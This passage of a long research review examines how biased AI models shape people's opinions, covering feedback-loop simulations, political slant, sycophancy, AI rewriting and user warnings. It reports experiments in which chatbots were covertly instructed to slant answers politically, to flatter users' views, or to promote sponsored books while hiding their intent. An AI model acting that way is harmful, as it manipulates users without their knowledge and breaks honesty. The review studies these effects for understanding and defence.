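People may also behave differently when they know that an AI will learn from them. *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, a news article from Washington University in St. Louis, describes an experiment in which participants training an AI rejected offers that seemed unfair, and kept doing so when there was no longer any need. Models trained on such choices would learn from people who were not behaving as they normally do.

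Other experiments have mixed people and AI in networks where each learns from the others' output. According to *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), AI-only groups lost diversity when they revised stories, while mixed groups kept a better balance between creativity and diversity. Early results from another experiment suggest that opinions are less polarised in mixed networks. These findings are about diversity and polarisation, so a mixed group could still share a bias, but they suggest that results from AI-only groups may not apply once people take part.

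### What simulations add

Simulations can run for many more rounds than experiments with people, but their results depend on their assumptions. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) examines models trained on a mix of human answers and answers from earlier models. Each round adds m new human answers and k answers from the latest model. People in this loop never change how they answer, so the loop isolates the effect of retraining.

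A short calculation shows why the mixture matters. Let H be the bias in the human answers, and suppose that each model's bias is d points larger than the average bias of its training data. After many rounds, the data's bias approaches (m × H + k × B) / (m + k), where B is the model's bias. Setting B equal to this average plus d gives

B = H + d × (m + k) / m

With a human bias of 3 points and d = 2, the model's bias levels off at 7 points if half of the new answers come from people, and at 23 points if only a tenth do. Fresh human answers thus limit the growth, but less so as people supply less of the data. They would also limit it less if the AI had already biased the people giving them.

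As with the faces, accuracy and bias could rise together in the *Data Feedback Loops* experiments, where image classifiers became more accurate but also more biased when retrained on more data. A developer who checks only accuracy could miss the growing bias.

Some simulated loops also level off when the AI does influence people. In *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), a recommendation system starts without bias but changes how users respond to its recommendations. As it learns from these responses, its errors grow for about 10,000 steps and then stop growing. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) studies language models that learn from their own output, with no people involved. Passing on 50,000 passages of text in each generation slowed the growth of bias but did not prevent it.

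An AI can also bias its future training data by choosing what people see. Sun, Nasraoui and Shafto (2020), in *Evolution and impact of bias in human and machine learning algorithm interaction*, simulated a system that showed people items it expected them to find relevant and then learned from their reactions. People couldn't correct its mistakes about items they never saw. The system risked hiding 4% of the relevant items in one simulation and 75% in another that used real ratings.

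*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) examines when a feedback loop between people and AI will lead a whole group to a false belief. In its mathematical model, one AI and a group of people estimate the same unknown number. People take measurements and tell the AI what they believe, and the AI combines these beliefs and announces the result. Each person treats the announcement as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what they told the AI.

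Let λ₁ be how much the AI trusts each person and λ₂ how much each person trusts the AI, where 1 means as much as they trust themselves. The group settles on a false answer if

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

With 100 people, trust of just over 0.1 in each direction crosses the threshold. Above the threshold, counting the same evidence repeatedly makes everyone's confidence grow exponentially, while new measurements arrive at a steady rate. New evidence soon has almost no effect, and the group keeps whatever error it had. Below the threshold, new evidence keeps enough influence for the group to find the right answer. Qiu and colleagues note that people may trust an AI less as the number of people it learns from grows, so a large group won't necessarily cross the threshold.

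The model by Qiu and colleagues describes a random error that becomes permanent, rather than a shared bias that grows. It also assumes that nobody realises the AI is repeating what people told it. The researchers simulated the process with 100 AI agents and no human participants. The agents consulted an AI authority about political and social questions, and their beliefs converged.

The researchers also looked for signs of such a loop in real conversations with ChatGPT. The range of concepts in users' messages narrowed suddenly after some new versions were released and stayed narrower, although in some cases it grew over time. A drop would fit a loop in which people absorb ideas from a model that learned from people like them. But a new version can also attract different users or change what people use it for, and either could narrow the range without changing anyone's beliefs.

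## Chatbots instructed to favour one political side

A chatbot can push a political view by trying to persuade the user, or just by giving slanted answers while it helps with something else. Suppose a resident asks how a plan to close the high street to cars would work. A chatbot instructed to persuade her would look for her doubts and argue against them. One that only slanted its answers would explain the plan, but mention cleaner air several times and lost trade hardly at all.

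Many experiments test chatbots that are told to persuade people. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), for example, researchers told chatbots from four companies to persuade people about the minimum wage or college tuition for immigrants. Such experiments show what a campaign could do on purpose, but they are less informative about everyday use, where people want information or advice. Some protections also work only against chatbots that are trying to persuade. According to *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), chatbots persuade people less when they disclose that aim, but a chatbot that only gives slanted information or advice has no such aim to disclose.

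### How the researchers installed the slant

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 299 Americans, 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats, to a liberal, conservative or neutral model. Participants knew only that they would use AI language models. Each completed two tasks and could type whatever they liked, but had to send between 3 and 20 messages per conversation. They sent five on average.

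All three models were GPT-3.5-turbo, with a different hidden instruction before every message. The conservative model's instruction began "Respond as a radical right US Republican" and named the side to take on the topic. The liberal model's instruction did the same for a "radical left US Democrat". Both models were also instructed to avoid the first person and words that would reveal their politics. The researchers tried several wordings and chose "radical" over "far" because it produced a strong slant that was harder to notice. The neutral model was also instructed, to respond as a neutral US citizen, so it was not an ordinary chatbot.

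The researchers checked the models' slants with the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire that places people on an economic and a social scale. The two biased models scored on their intended sides. The neutral model declined to take a stance on 76% of the questions, compared with 6% for the conservative model and none for the liberal one.

The models were not instructed to change anyone's mind, but helping and persuading are hard to separate here. In the second task, for example, the conservative model was told that it wanted more money for public safety and veterans, and in some conversations it kept defending that position after participants objected.

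### Opinions on obscure topics

In the first task, people used the model to learn about two little-known political topics. Conservatives tend to support one of them, which was either covenant marriage (a marriage that is harder to end than an ordinary one) or unilateralism (acting alone in foreign policy). Liberals tend to support the other, which was either the Lacey Act of 1900 (a law against wildlife trafficking) or zoning that allows apartment buildings. Participants mostly used the model like a search engine. About 81% of the conversations opened with a question such as "What is covenant marriage?", and only about 6% of participants asked for the model's opinion.

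The table compares how people's opinions changed with each biased model and with the neutral one. Positive numbers mean a more conservative shift and negative numbers a more liberal one. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Topics | Participants | Liberal model | Conservative model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | Democrats | −0.85* | +0.98* |
| Conservative | Republicans | −0.79* | +0.19 |
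| Liberal | Democrats | +0.01 | +1.44* |
| Liberal | Republicans | +0.20 | +1.42* |

These numbers are logistic regression coefficients, so raising e to the power of each one gives an odds ratio. For Democrats discussing conservative topics, the odds of a more conservative shift were about 2.7 times (e^0.98) as high with the conservative model as with the neutral one.

People often shifted away from their own party's views. Democrats shifted towards the conservative model's side on both kinds of topic, and Republicans shifted towards the liberal model's side on conservative topics.

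The liberal model had no detectable effect on support for liberal topics, apparently because the neutral model had already raised that support in both parties. For example, a conservative who learns that the Lacey Act punishes wildlife traffickers may well support it. The increase in the neutral group also makes the two largest numbers in the table harder to interpret. The conservative model may have turned people against the liberal topics, or it may only have prevented the increase in support seen in the neutral group.

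### Dividing a city budget

In the second task, participants played a mayor dividing leftover money between public safety, veterans, schools and welfare. Fisher and colleagues expected conservatives to favour public safety and veterans, and liberals to favour schools and welfare. Participants proposed a split, received the model's comments, discussed them and submitted a final split. This time, 48% of participants asked the model for its opinion.

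The largest changes occurred when the model opposed the participant's party. The table gives them in percentage points of the budget, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Area | Democrats with the conservative model | Republicans with the liberal model |
|---|---|---|
| Public safety | +3.0 (0.8 to 5.2) | −6.6 (−9.3 to −3.9) |
| Veterans | +5.5 (3.0 to 8.0) | −1.8 (−4.4 to 0.7) |
| Schools | −5.7 (−9.0 to −2.4) | +5.0 (2.6 to 7.4) |
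| Welfare | −2.7 (−4.7 to −0.8) | +3.4 (1.7 to 5.2) |

Both groups moved about 8.4% of the budget to the other party's priorities. One Democrat protested that schools were already underfunded, but after the model argued for veterans, the Democrat agreed that veterans deserved special care and moved 10% of the budget from schools to them.

However, the table shows changes from people's own first proposals, and talking to the neutral model could have caused some of the same changes. Only four of the eight changes differ significantly from the neutral group's: the Democrats' for veterans and schools, and the Republicans' for public safety and schools. When the model shared the participant's politics, all eight changes differed significantly from the neutral group's. The biased models therefore influenced people on both sides, but the evidence is more consistent for people who already shared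 the model's politics.

### Did it help to notice the bias or know about AI?

After both tasks, 54% of the people who had talked with a biased model said it was likely or definitely biased. Figures in the paper's appendix imply that about 15% of the neutral group said the same about theirs.

Fisher and colleagues found no sign that noticing the bias reduced its influence, but their analysis could easily have missed such an effect. If noticing halved the influence of both models, people who noticed the conservative model's bias would shift less to the right, and people who noticed the liberal model's bias would shift less to the left. The analysis estimated a single effect of noticing on rightward movement for both models combined, so these two differences would largely cancel out. The researchers also warn that the groups were small and that people judged the bias only after the conversations,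 which may have affected their judgment.

The same problem affects the paper's more hopeful finding, that knowing about AI offers some protection. About 40% of participants said they knew more about AI than most people. Among Democrats discussing conservative topics, the opinions of those who said this shifted further left than the others' (−0.79, p = 0.01). Such a shift would mean resisting the conservative model but following the liberal one more closely. Accounting for knowledge also barely changed the estimated effects of the two models. None of the other three comparisons in the first task was significant, and only two of eight in the budget task were close to significant.

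Fisher and colleagues call this result a hypothesis for further research because they could not assign knowledge at random. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) has since reported randomised tests of a short lesson about AI.

In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026), 705 Americans checked political headlines with a left-leaning or right-leaning chatbot. Participants saw which news outlets each chatbot relied on, such as The Guardian or Fox News, and most recognised its politics. Trust in a true headline rose by about one point on a five-point scale when the chatbot correctly confirmed it, and fell by about as much when the chatbot wrongly called it false.

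Political distance between the person and the chatbot made little difference. It mattered mainly for true headlines far from the person's politics, which gained less trust when the chatbot was also distant. This shows that people accept verdicts from a chatbot whose politics they can see and don't share, but not that the slant changed their political opinions, because both chatbots usually gave the correct verdict.

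### What the biased models did differently

Fisher and colleagues also examined the budget conversations to see how the biased models made their case. They had GPT-4 label each conversation using a list of 23 persuasion techniques, and people who checked 5% of the conversations judged 96% of the labels reasonable. (They did not look for techniques that GPT-4 had missed.)

All three models, including the neutral one, relied mostly on the same techniques, which researchers classify as persuasion: appeals to values, appeals to authority, repetition and exaggerated claims about consequences. The differences between the models fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07), and a second list of techniques gave a similar result.

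The models differed much more clearly in framing, meaning which aspects of an issue they emphasised. Compared with the neutral model's answers, the liberal model's focused more on fairness and the economy, with references to a more equitable society. The conservative model's answers focused more on security, health and safety, and mentioned veterans' sacrifices. A user watching for manipulative tricks might miss the slant in an answer because it lies in what the answer leaves out.

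It remains unclear whether the framing caused the shifts. A model that recommends more money for the police will naturally talk about safety, and participants may have responded to the recommendation itself. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to vary the framing while keeping the recommended budget the same.

### Would people resist on familiar issues?

People have little reason to resist a chatbot's slant on obscure topics. Depending on their party and the topic, 53% to 75% of participants said they had no prior knowledge of it. The first survey let them answer that they didn't know enough to say, but the second did not, so some had to take a side for the first time. When Fisher and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the uninformed participants, most of the estimates were similar. This suggests that a slanted chatbot can shape opinions as people form them, but it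 doesn't show that a chatbot can overturn opinions they already hold.

In *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026), participants received AI search results that favoured or opposed ranked-choice voting, in which voters rank the candidates. The slant strongly affected their attitudes, but had a weaker effect on people who had already come across the system. These people may also differ in other ways, such as their interest in politics, so familiarity may not fully explain the weaker effect.

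The budget task provides some evidence about familiar issues, since most Americans have views on police and schools. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested another familiar issue, defence spending. Its 336 participants gave their preferred level of spending on an eight-point scale before and after talking to a chatbot that argued for cuts, argued for increases or stayed neutral.

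Preferences fell by 0.44 points with the chatbot that argued for cuts, rose by 0.18 with the one that argued for increases and fell by 0.25 with the neutral one. The two slanted chatbots left people 0.63 points further apart, but only the one that argued for increases differed significantly from the neutral one. Both slanted chatbots were told to convince the user, so this is evidence about persuasion rather than slanted help. Another 178 people dropped out or did not finish, some because they sent fewer than six messages. If one chatbot annoyed people more than the others, the remaining groups may no longer have been comparable.

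Wise and colleagues also report a backfire effect, in which people move away from a chatbot that contradicts their values. Of the 35 conservatives who talked with the chatbot that argued for cuts, 12 moved towards higher spending, compared with 9 of the 35 who talked with the neutral chatbot. A difference of three people could easily be due to chance. Among liberals who talked with the chatbot that argued for increases, 37% moved towards higher spending and 11% towards lower spending, which does not suggest a backfire.

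### Were the budgets real opinions?

A participant playing a mayor has nothing to lose by accepting an adviser's suggestion. One Democrat began with an equal split across the four areas, told the liberal model they would take its advice to give more to schools and welfare, and raised each from 25% to 35%. This participant followed advice, but might still vote against higher welfare spending. Although the instructions asked for a final split that represented the participant's own opinion, Fisher and colleagues did not separately measure attitudes to the four areas afterwards.

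This objection applies less to the first task, which asked people directly whether they supported each policy. Wise and colleagues also asked about real government spending. These results make it unlikely that the shifts were merely part of playing a game, although the budget figures probably overstate how much people's attitudes changed.

In both studies, people answered the final questions right after the conversation. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that their results can't show whether the shifts lasted. Other studies, using openly persuasive chatbots, have followed people for longer.

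### Chatbots that agree with everyone

A sycophantic chatbot favours whichever side the user already supports, so it can push supporters and opponents of a policy apart without changing the average opinion, whereas a fixed slant moves both groups in the same direction. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found in three experiments with 3,285 people that brief political conversations with sycophantic chatbots made attitudes more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable chatbots did the opposite. The main cause was one-sided facts rather than flattery. Ordinary chatbots may not be sycophantic enough to have this effect. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), 1,500 people made a range of decisions, from investments to support for public policies. The standard chatbot offered 63% more arguments for a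 person's initial leaning than against it, yet it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together than no conversation did, probably because it still told them things they had not considered. A more sycophantic version weakened this effect but did not push people further apart than no conversation did. Sycophancy may also affect confidence without changing opinions. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), 200 people discussed three policy questions with a chatbot. Its degree of sycophancy had no significant effect on how often they changed their opinions, but a chatbot told to put accuracy before agreement was more likely than the standard one to leave them less confident.

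## Models that nobody told to take a side

Few people use a chatbot that was deliberately given a slant, like those Fisher and colleagues tested. They are far more likely to encounter a default slant, which a model shows without being told to take a side. Stable Diffusion's pictures of financial managers had a similar slant. It is less clear whether a default slant influences people than whether a deliberate one does.

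### Small on average, large on single topics

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compares language models with members of Congress, Supreme Court justices and American voters. Its first version covered 31 models and its 2026 revision covers 43. Most of the models seem moderate compared with the justices, but they seem very liberal compared with voters, closest to those who call themselves strong Democrats.

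A model's average can also hide its slant on single topics. The researchers gave the models 46 policy questions from a large national survey. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered like a strong Democrat on nearly every issue. Mistral Nemo, from the French company Mistral, was strongly liberal on healthcare, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative on gun control and police. If a strongly liberal position counts as −1 and a strongly conservative one as +1, the average of those five is (−3 + 2) / 5 = −0.2. That looks close to neutral, but the model isn't neutral on any of the five topics, and someone who asks it about gun control still encounters its conservative slant.

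Survey questions force a model to choose a side, which most users don't do. The researchers therefore asked five newer models political questions that real people had asked ChatGPT, then had three other language models label the answers to 883 of these questions as liberal, conservative or neutral. The original ChatGPT answers were 81% neutral, and liberal answers outnumbered conservative ones by 6 percentage points. The gap was largest for Mistral Large 3, at about 24 points, but 64% of its answers were neutral. Grok 4.1 Fast, from Elon Musk's company xAI, had a gap of only 7 points because its slants partly cancelled out. It leaned conservative on war and liberal on criminal justice. The labels are rough, since the three labeling models often labeled the same answer differently.

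### A first test, before the 2024 election

While Joe Biden was still running for re-election, *Hidden Persuaders* tested how language models' default slant affects voters. When 18 models were each asked to vote 100 times, 16 chose Biden every time. Then 695 registered voters each had five exchanges about Biden and Donald Trump with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 or GPT-4 Turbo.

Voters divided 100 points between the two candidates before and after the conversation. If more than 50 points counts as a vote, Biden led by 317 to 312 beforehand and by 333 to 301 afterwards. His lead grew from 0.7% to 4.6% of the 695 voters. Only 36 people changed category, and 16 of them were neutral voters who moved to Biden.

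This 3.9-point change was not measured against a control group. One participant said that simply writing down their thoughts had made them more confident in their position. If voters who only wrote about the candidates had moved 2 points towards Biden, about half of the change would have nothing to do with AI.

The researchers recruited 240 voters who wrote about the candidates' policies without a chatbot. People who talked with a model gave Biden 1.5 to 2.3 more of their 100 points than this group did, depending on the model. This difference is better evidence than the margin, which depends heavily on the few people near 50 points.

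It was still a weak control group. Most of its members took part on different days from the chatbot users, so assignment to the groups was not random. The groups may therefore have contained different kinds of people, although news between those days can't directly explain the shift, because everyone answered both surveys in one sitting. A bigger problem is that the control group read nothing. The chatbot users received information as well as a slant, and afterwards they felt warmer towards both candidates, though more so towards Biden. GPT-4 Turbo had the largest estimated effect even though it was the least pro-Biden of the three models, but the differences between models could easily be due to chance. A third group with a balanced chatbot could have shown how much of the shift came from the slant.

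The models were also not quite set up as they are in everyday use, because a hidden instruction required every answer to include the model's "own subjective thoughts" on the candidates' policies. The instruction didn't say whom to favour, but it did make the models give opinions they might not otherwise have included.

*DeliberationBench* (2026) has a design closer to ordinary use. It told its models only to keep their name and maker secret. The control group chatted with a model about travel, so both groups talked with an AI but only one received information about policy.

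### Conversations without instructions

The first version of *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* reported an experiment from early 2025 with about 1,500 people. They gave their views on four policy proposals, and random assignment determined for each one whether they first talked with a chatbot that had strong views on it. Two-thirds of their messages were requests for information, and only 3.5% were requests for the chatbot's own position. Talking with the chatbot made people 5 percentage points more likely to share its preference.

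A new experiment, in the 2026 revision, did not find this effect. It had 1,523 participants, who each considered one proposal on gun control, immigration, police and taxes. For each proposal, chance assigned them to one of six conditions:

- no conversation
- a conversation with a model instructed to present both sides
- a conversation with a model that leans conservative on the topic, or with one that leans liberal, with no instruction to take a side
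- a conversation with a model of either kind that did have an instruction to argue its side

After a three-minute conversation, people chose to support or oppose the proposal. Models without an instruction shifted answers 0.2 percentage points away from their own lean (odds ratio 0.98, 95% confidence interval 0.82 to 1.17). Converted at the same rate as the paper's other results, the upper end of that interval is a shift of about 1.4 points toward the model's lean. Models instructed to argue moved people 10.6 points further than models without an instruction. The paper also reports an average effect of 3.5 points across all the slanted conversations, but that effect comes from the conversations with an instruction, so it doesn't measure default slant.

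The later result deserves more weight. In the earlier experiment, people with a chatbot took a median of 225 seconds to answer, compared with 16 seconds for those without one, so the 5 points could partly reflect the extra time spent on the question. The later experiment avoided this problem by comparing models that leaned in opposite directions. Still, time alone doesn't obviously explain the difference, because people who had the balanced conversation answered much like those who had none. The models had also changed between the two experiments, and newer ones may express their views less.

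The researchers chose these models for their answers to survey questions, and that slant may hardly have appeared when people asked ordinary questions. One sign of this is that conversations ended on the model's expected side 60% of the time when it had an instruction to argue, but only 50% of the time when it did not. If nearly all conversations ended on one side or the other, a model with no lean would also produce 50%. The experiment therefore shows that these models did not move people in a short conversation, but not that people would resist a default slant they could see in the answers.

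### Summaries of history

Readers have less control over a summary than over a conversation. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, asked 1,912 Americans to read about two events, the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and the student protests of 1968 that led to ethnic studies departments. The study randomly assigned people to read either Wikipedia's account or one of three summaries by GPT-4o. One summary came from a neutral prompt to act as a historian and teacher. The other two were deliberately slanted, one liberal and one conservative. All of them were factually accurate but differed in emphasis.

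Readers then answered questions about related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

| Text | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – | – |
| GPT-4o, neutral request | 3.57 | +0.10 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal slant | 3.67 | +0.21 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative slant | 3.36 | −0.11 | −0.13 |

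The neutral request moved people about half as far as the deliberately liberal one. Its effect is close to the smallest the experiment could detect, because with four groups of about 480 people, the margin of error on d is roughly ±0.13.

When Shu and colleagues analyzed liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, they found no significant effect of the neutral request in any group, and a further analysis gave moderate evidence of no effect. The overall result is an average over these groups, so if it is real, at least one group must have shifted. The groups were probably too small for that shift to be detected, but the lack of a significant effect in any of them is another reason to treat the 0.10 as tentative.

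The experiment also compares two sources, neither of which is perfectly neutral. If Wikipedia's articles on these events lean slightly conservative, a balanced summary would have looked liberal beside them. The comparison is still the relevant one for someone deciding where to look up a strike.

Daniel Karell, one of the researchers, expected to find no effect. In *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026), he said that the effect probably appeared because few people know these events, and that a summary of the September 11 attacks would probably have changed no opinions. GPT-4o wrote liberal-leaning summaries of many similar events, such as anti-union protests, but the researchers tested summaries of only two events on readers.

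### How default slant compares with installed slant

In the history experiment, the model's default slant had half the effect of a deliberately added liberal slant. In the 2026 conversations, the default slant had no detectable effect, but instructing the model to argue had a clear effect.

The two outcomes use different scales, but if opinion on a proposal is split about evenly, a d of 0.14 corresponds to roughly 5 or 6 percentage points. The conversation experiment would very probably have detected a shift that large, so a difference in precision doesn't fully explain why the studies disagree. A plausible reason is that most Americans have heard arguments about gun control and taxes, but few have heard of the Seattle strike.

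Comparisons with the other experiments are looser. The assistants in the 2023 co-writing experiment shifted attitudes by about 0.2 standard deviations, somewhat more than GPT-4o's neutral summaries, but the control group had no AI or other text to read. Fisher and colleagues measured a shift of 8.4% of an imaginary budget, and the experiments on default slant have no comparable measure. The shifts of 1.5 to 2.3 points in *Hidden Persuaders* are smaller, but they concern a choice between two famous candidates, and voters are notoriously hard to sway on such choices.

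### Reviews that become more positive

Default leanings can also affect decisions unrelated to politics. Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, found that people were more willing to buy a product after reading an AI summary of a review than after reading the review itself. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 70 people took part, and those who read summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the originals. The university describes this as "32% more likely", but it is a difference of 32 percentage points, or a relative increase of about 62%.

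This effect is much larger than any of the political ones. But few people have strong convictions about headlamps, and saying you would buy one doesn't commit you to buying it. The researchers also picked examples in which the summary had drastically changed the tone of the review, for instance from negative to positive.

Such changes are rare. An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), reports on four models' summaries of 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics. Only 1.4% to 2.2% of the summaries turned a negative review into a positive one. The most common change was from positive to neutral, which occurred in 6% to 7% of summaries for three models and 21% for the fourth.

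If 2% of summaries turned negative reviews positive and each of these raised the share of willing buyers by 32 percentage points, the average effect over all summaries would be 0.02 × 32, or about 0.6 points. Summaries that toned down praise could cancel this out or outweigh it. The experiment shows that people respond strongly when a summary changes a review's tone, but not that AI summaries make people buy more in general.

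### Posts that AI has rewritten

When people ask an AI to improve a text, the AI's default lean can change what they appear to think. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*, an AI wrote paragraphs based on the ratings, notes or text of writers from Britain, who edited only 23% of the paragraphs. On scales of 0 to 100, readers judged the writers 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident from these paragraphs than from the writers' own words.

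This lean makes supporters sound more supportive and opponents more opposed, so it could make a debate look more polarised without favouring either side.

The researchers then measured whether readers' own opinions changed. They asked 7,996 new readers to rate their agreement with political proposals before and after reading a paragraph. AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers 1.4 points further towards the writer's side than paragraphs people had written alone. The difference was 2.9 points where the AI had changed the impression of the writer a lot, but there was no reliable difference where the AI had changed that impression only a little.

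The AI changed the impression of the writer most when the original text was weak. A writer who had sounded unsure gained 18 points in apparent confidence, while one who already sounded confident gained fewer than 3. The most distorted paragraphs may therefore have been more persuasive partly because they replaced the poorest arguments, which makes it hard to tell whether the distortion itself persuades people.

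Telling a model to preserve people's opinions does not reliably solve the problem. Adding such an instruction reduced the writers' apparent extremity only from 7.4 to 6.2 points, a drop that could be due to chance. Generating several drafts and automatically choosing the one closest to the writer's own position reduced it to 3.4 points, but the share of writers who preferred the AI's version to their own also fell, from 59% to 49%.

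Some AI rewriting shifts the opinions in a text in a consistent direction. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) had nine models edit human-written arguments and posts, with instructions to keep the writer's voice and meaning. Software scored the opinion in each text before and after the edit. The models tended to shift texts towards gun control, for example, and against atheism, even though they gave favourable answers about atheism when asked directly. Overall, their edits only loosely matched their stated opinions (a correlation of 0.41), so a political questionnaire may be a poor guide to how a model changes people's writing.

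This part of the study measured texts without having people write or read them, as did the researchers' test of "Explain this post", a feature on the social network X that uses Grok to add context. Using X's published instructions, they found that Grok supported posts against abortion more often than posts in favour of abortion rights, and they traced this to a single guideline in the instructions. An operator can therefore create a slant without telling a model which side to take.

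### What might happen in a network

Tsirtsis and colleagues also used a mathematical model and simulations to study what would happen if an AI edited everyone's posts. The connections between users came from real social networks, but the opinions changed according to a formula, so none of the results below were measured in people.

An opinion in the model is a number from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). When someone with opinion x writes a post, the AI pulls it towards a fixed point ν:

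Published opinion = m × x + (1 − m) × ν

Readers then update their opinions, giving weight λ to the opinion they started with and 1 − λ to the posts they see. Then everyone posts again.

The AI acts like an extra neighbour who influences everyone and whose opinion stays fixed. Suppose everyone starts at 0.50, and the AI has m = 0.9 and ν = 0.8. A single edit raises a post from 0.50 to 0.53. If people give their starting opinion a weight of 0.2, the group eventually settles at about 0.59, a shift almost three times as large as the first edit.

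The result depends heavily on how stubborn people are. With a weight of 0.5 instead of 0.2, the group settles at about 0.53 and the network amplifies nothing. The example also assumes that readers accept the edited posts as their neighbours' real opinions and keep moving towards them each round. The British readers, who read each paragraph once and from a stranger, moved only slightly further after an AI-assisted paragraph than after a human one. To find out which weight is realistic, researchers would have to let an AI edit a real group's messages and track the members' opinions over many rounds.

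## Whether awareness and warnings protect people

Many chatbots carry a notice that they can make mistakes, and under the European Union's AI Act, people who supervise high-impact AI are expected to understand its risk of bias. Both measures rely on people being able to correct for a bias they know about. Experiments on warnings have produced conflicting results, which are harder to interpret because "awareness" can mean three different things.

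### Three meanings of awareness

People may notice that an AI is biased, notice that it has influenced them, or be warned in advance that it could be biased. Any of these can happen without the others.

People can notice an AI's errors and still copy them. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, asked students how often an AI's advice on tissue samples had been wrong. Students who had been told nothing about its accuracy came closest to the true figure of 17%, estimating 22% on average, but they also copied its mistakes most often.

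A change in one's own thinking is harder to notice. Requarth (2026), in *Why expertise won’t protect you from AI’s influence*, points out that feedback on a draft can change which problems a writer thinks about, even if the writer rejects every suggested solution. The essay describes a study in which manipulated prices on property listings influenced estate agents and students equally. The students admitted this, but most of the agents denied it. People in the moving-dots experiment also underestimated the biased algorithm's influence, and most people in the 2023 co-writing experiment didn't think the assistant had affected their argument.

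Warning people in advance doesn't always protect them either. Requarth describes a 1997 experiment by Fogg and Nass in which a computer praised people for how they played a guessing game. The researchers had repeatedly told some of them that the praise had nothing to do with their performance, but these people still felt better about themselves and rated their own performance higher than people who received generic feedback did.

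In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had people choose an e-book with a chatbot's help. The researchers randomly chose a fifth of the books to be sponsored. When the chatbot was told to promote these books, 61% of people chose one, compared with 27% when it only listed them first. When people were also told about the promotion and each sponsored book was labelled, 56% chose one, a difference from 61% that could be due to chance. The warning and labels roughly doubled people's average score for identifying the promoted books, from 18% to 35%.

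When the chatbot had instructions to hide its intent, that score fell to 10%, but only 41% of people chose a sponsored book. A harder push was both easier to notice and more effective. People who notice an AI's slant may therefore be the ones it pushed hardest, so comparing them with people who didn't notice can't show whether noticing helps. Warnings are easier to test because researchers can assign them at random.

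### Warnings to people who write with AI

In their second co-writing experiment, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues warned some participants about the assistant's bias before the writing task and told others about it immediately afterwards. Neither reduced the shift in attitudes. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the team was very surprised, because similar warnings had worked against misinformation.

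Press reports describe the warning differently. Science News compares it to the notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes, and Scientific American describes it as a warning about misinformation. But Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that they had warned people the AI was going to be biased. The difference matters because a notice about mistakes encourages people to look for false statements, and a one-sided argument may not contain any.

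### Warnings about a diagnostic AI

Vicente and Matute had more success with warnings in 2026. They used the same kind of tissue task as in 2023, with an AI that was always wrong about one type of sample.

In the first experiment, 175 students were told either that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, that 80% were correct, or nothing about its accuracy. Participants in the other two experiments were recruited online, and all of them read that AI can help reduce human error. Some also read a general warning that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased. The third experiment added a group that read this warning but received no advice from the AI. The table shows how often people misclassified the type of sample that the AI always got wrong.

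| Experiment | Information | With the AI | After the AI was disconnected |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| First | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| First | Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| Second | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| Second | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| Third | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| Third | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| Third | General warning, never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

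People who received a warning made fewer errors in every comparison, but the benefit was not always clear. In the first experiment, the only significant difference was between people told the AI was "20% wrong" and people told nothing about its accuracy, and it appeared only in the second half of their work with the AI. The "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't establish that one wording is better. The general warning clearly helped in the second experiment, but in the third it made almost no difference while the AI was giving advice.

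Vicente and Matute nevertheless conclude from the third experiment that the warning protected people once the AI was gone. They reason that people who were warned no longer differed significantly from people who had never used the AI, whereas people who were not warned still did. But the warned group, at 15%, was nine points above the group that had never used the AI (6%) and nine points below the group that was not warned (24%). If the first gap is too small to show that the AI still influenced the warned group, the second is also too small to show that the warning helped.

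The second and third experiments used the same warning, so combining them gives a clearer estimate of its effect. A rough calculation from their averages and standard deviations suggests that the warning reduced errors by about 12 percentage points after the AI was disconnected (95% confidence interval 5 to 18). The warning therefore probably kept helping people after the AI's advice stopped, at least for the few minutes they worked alone.

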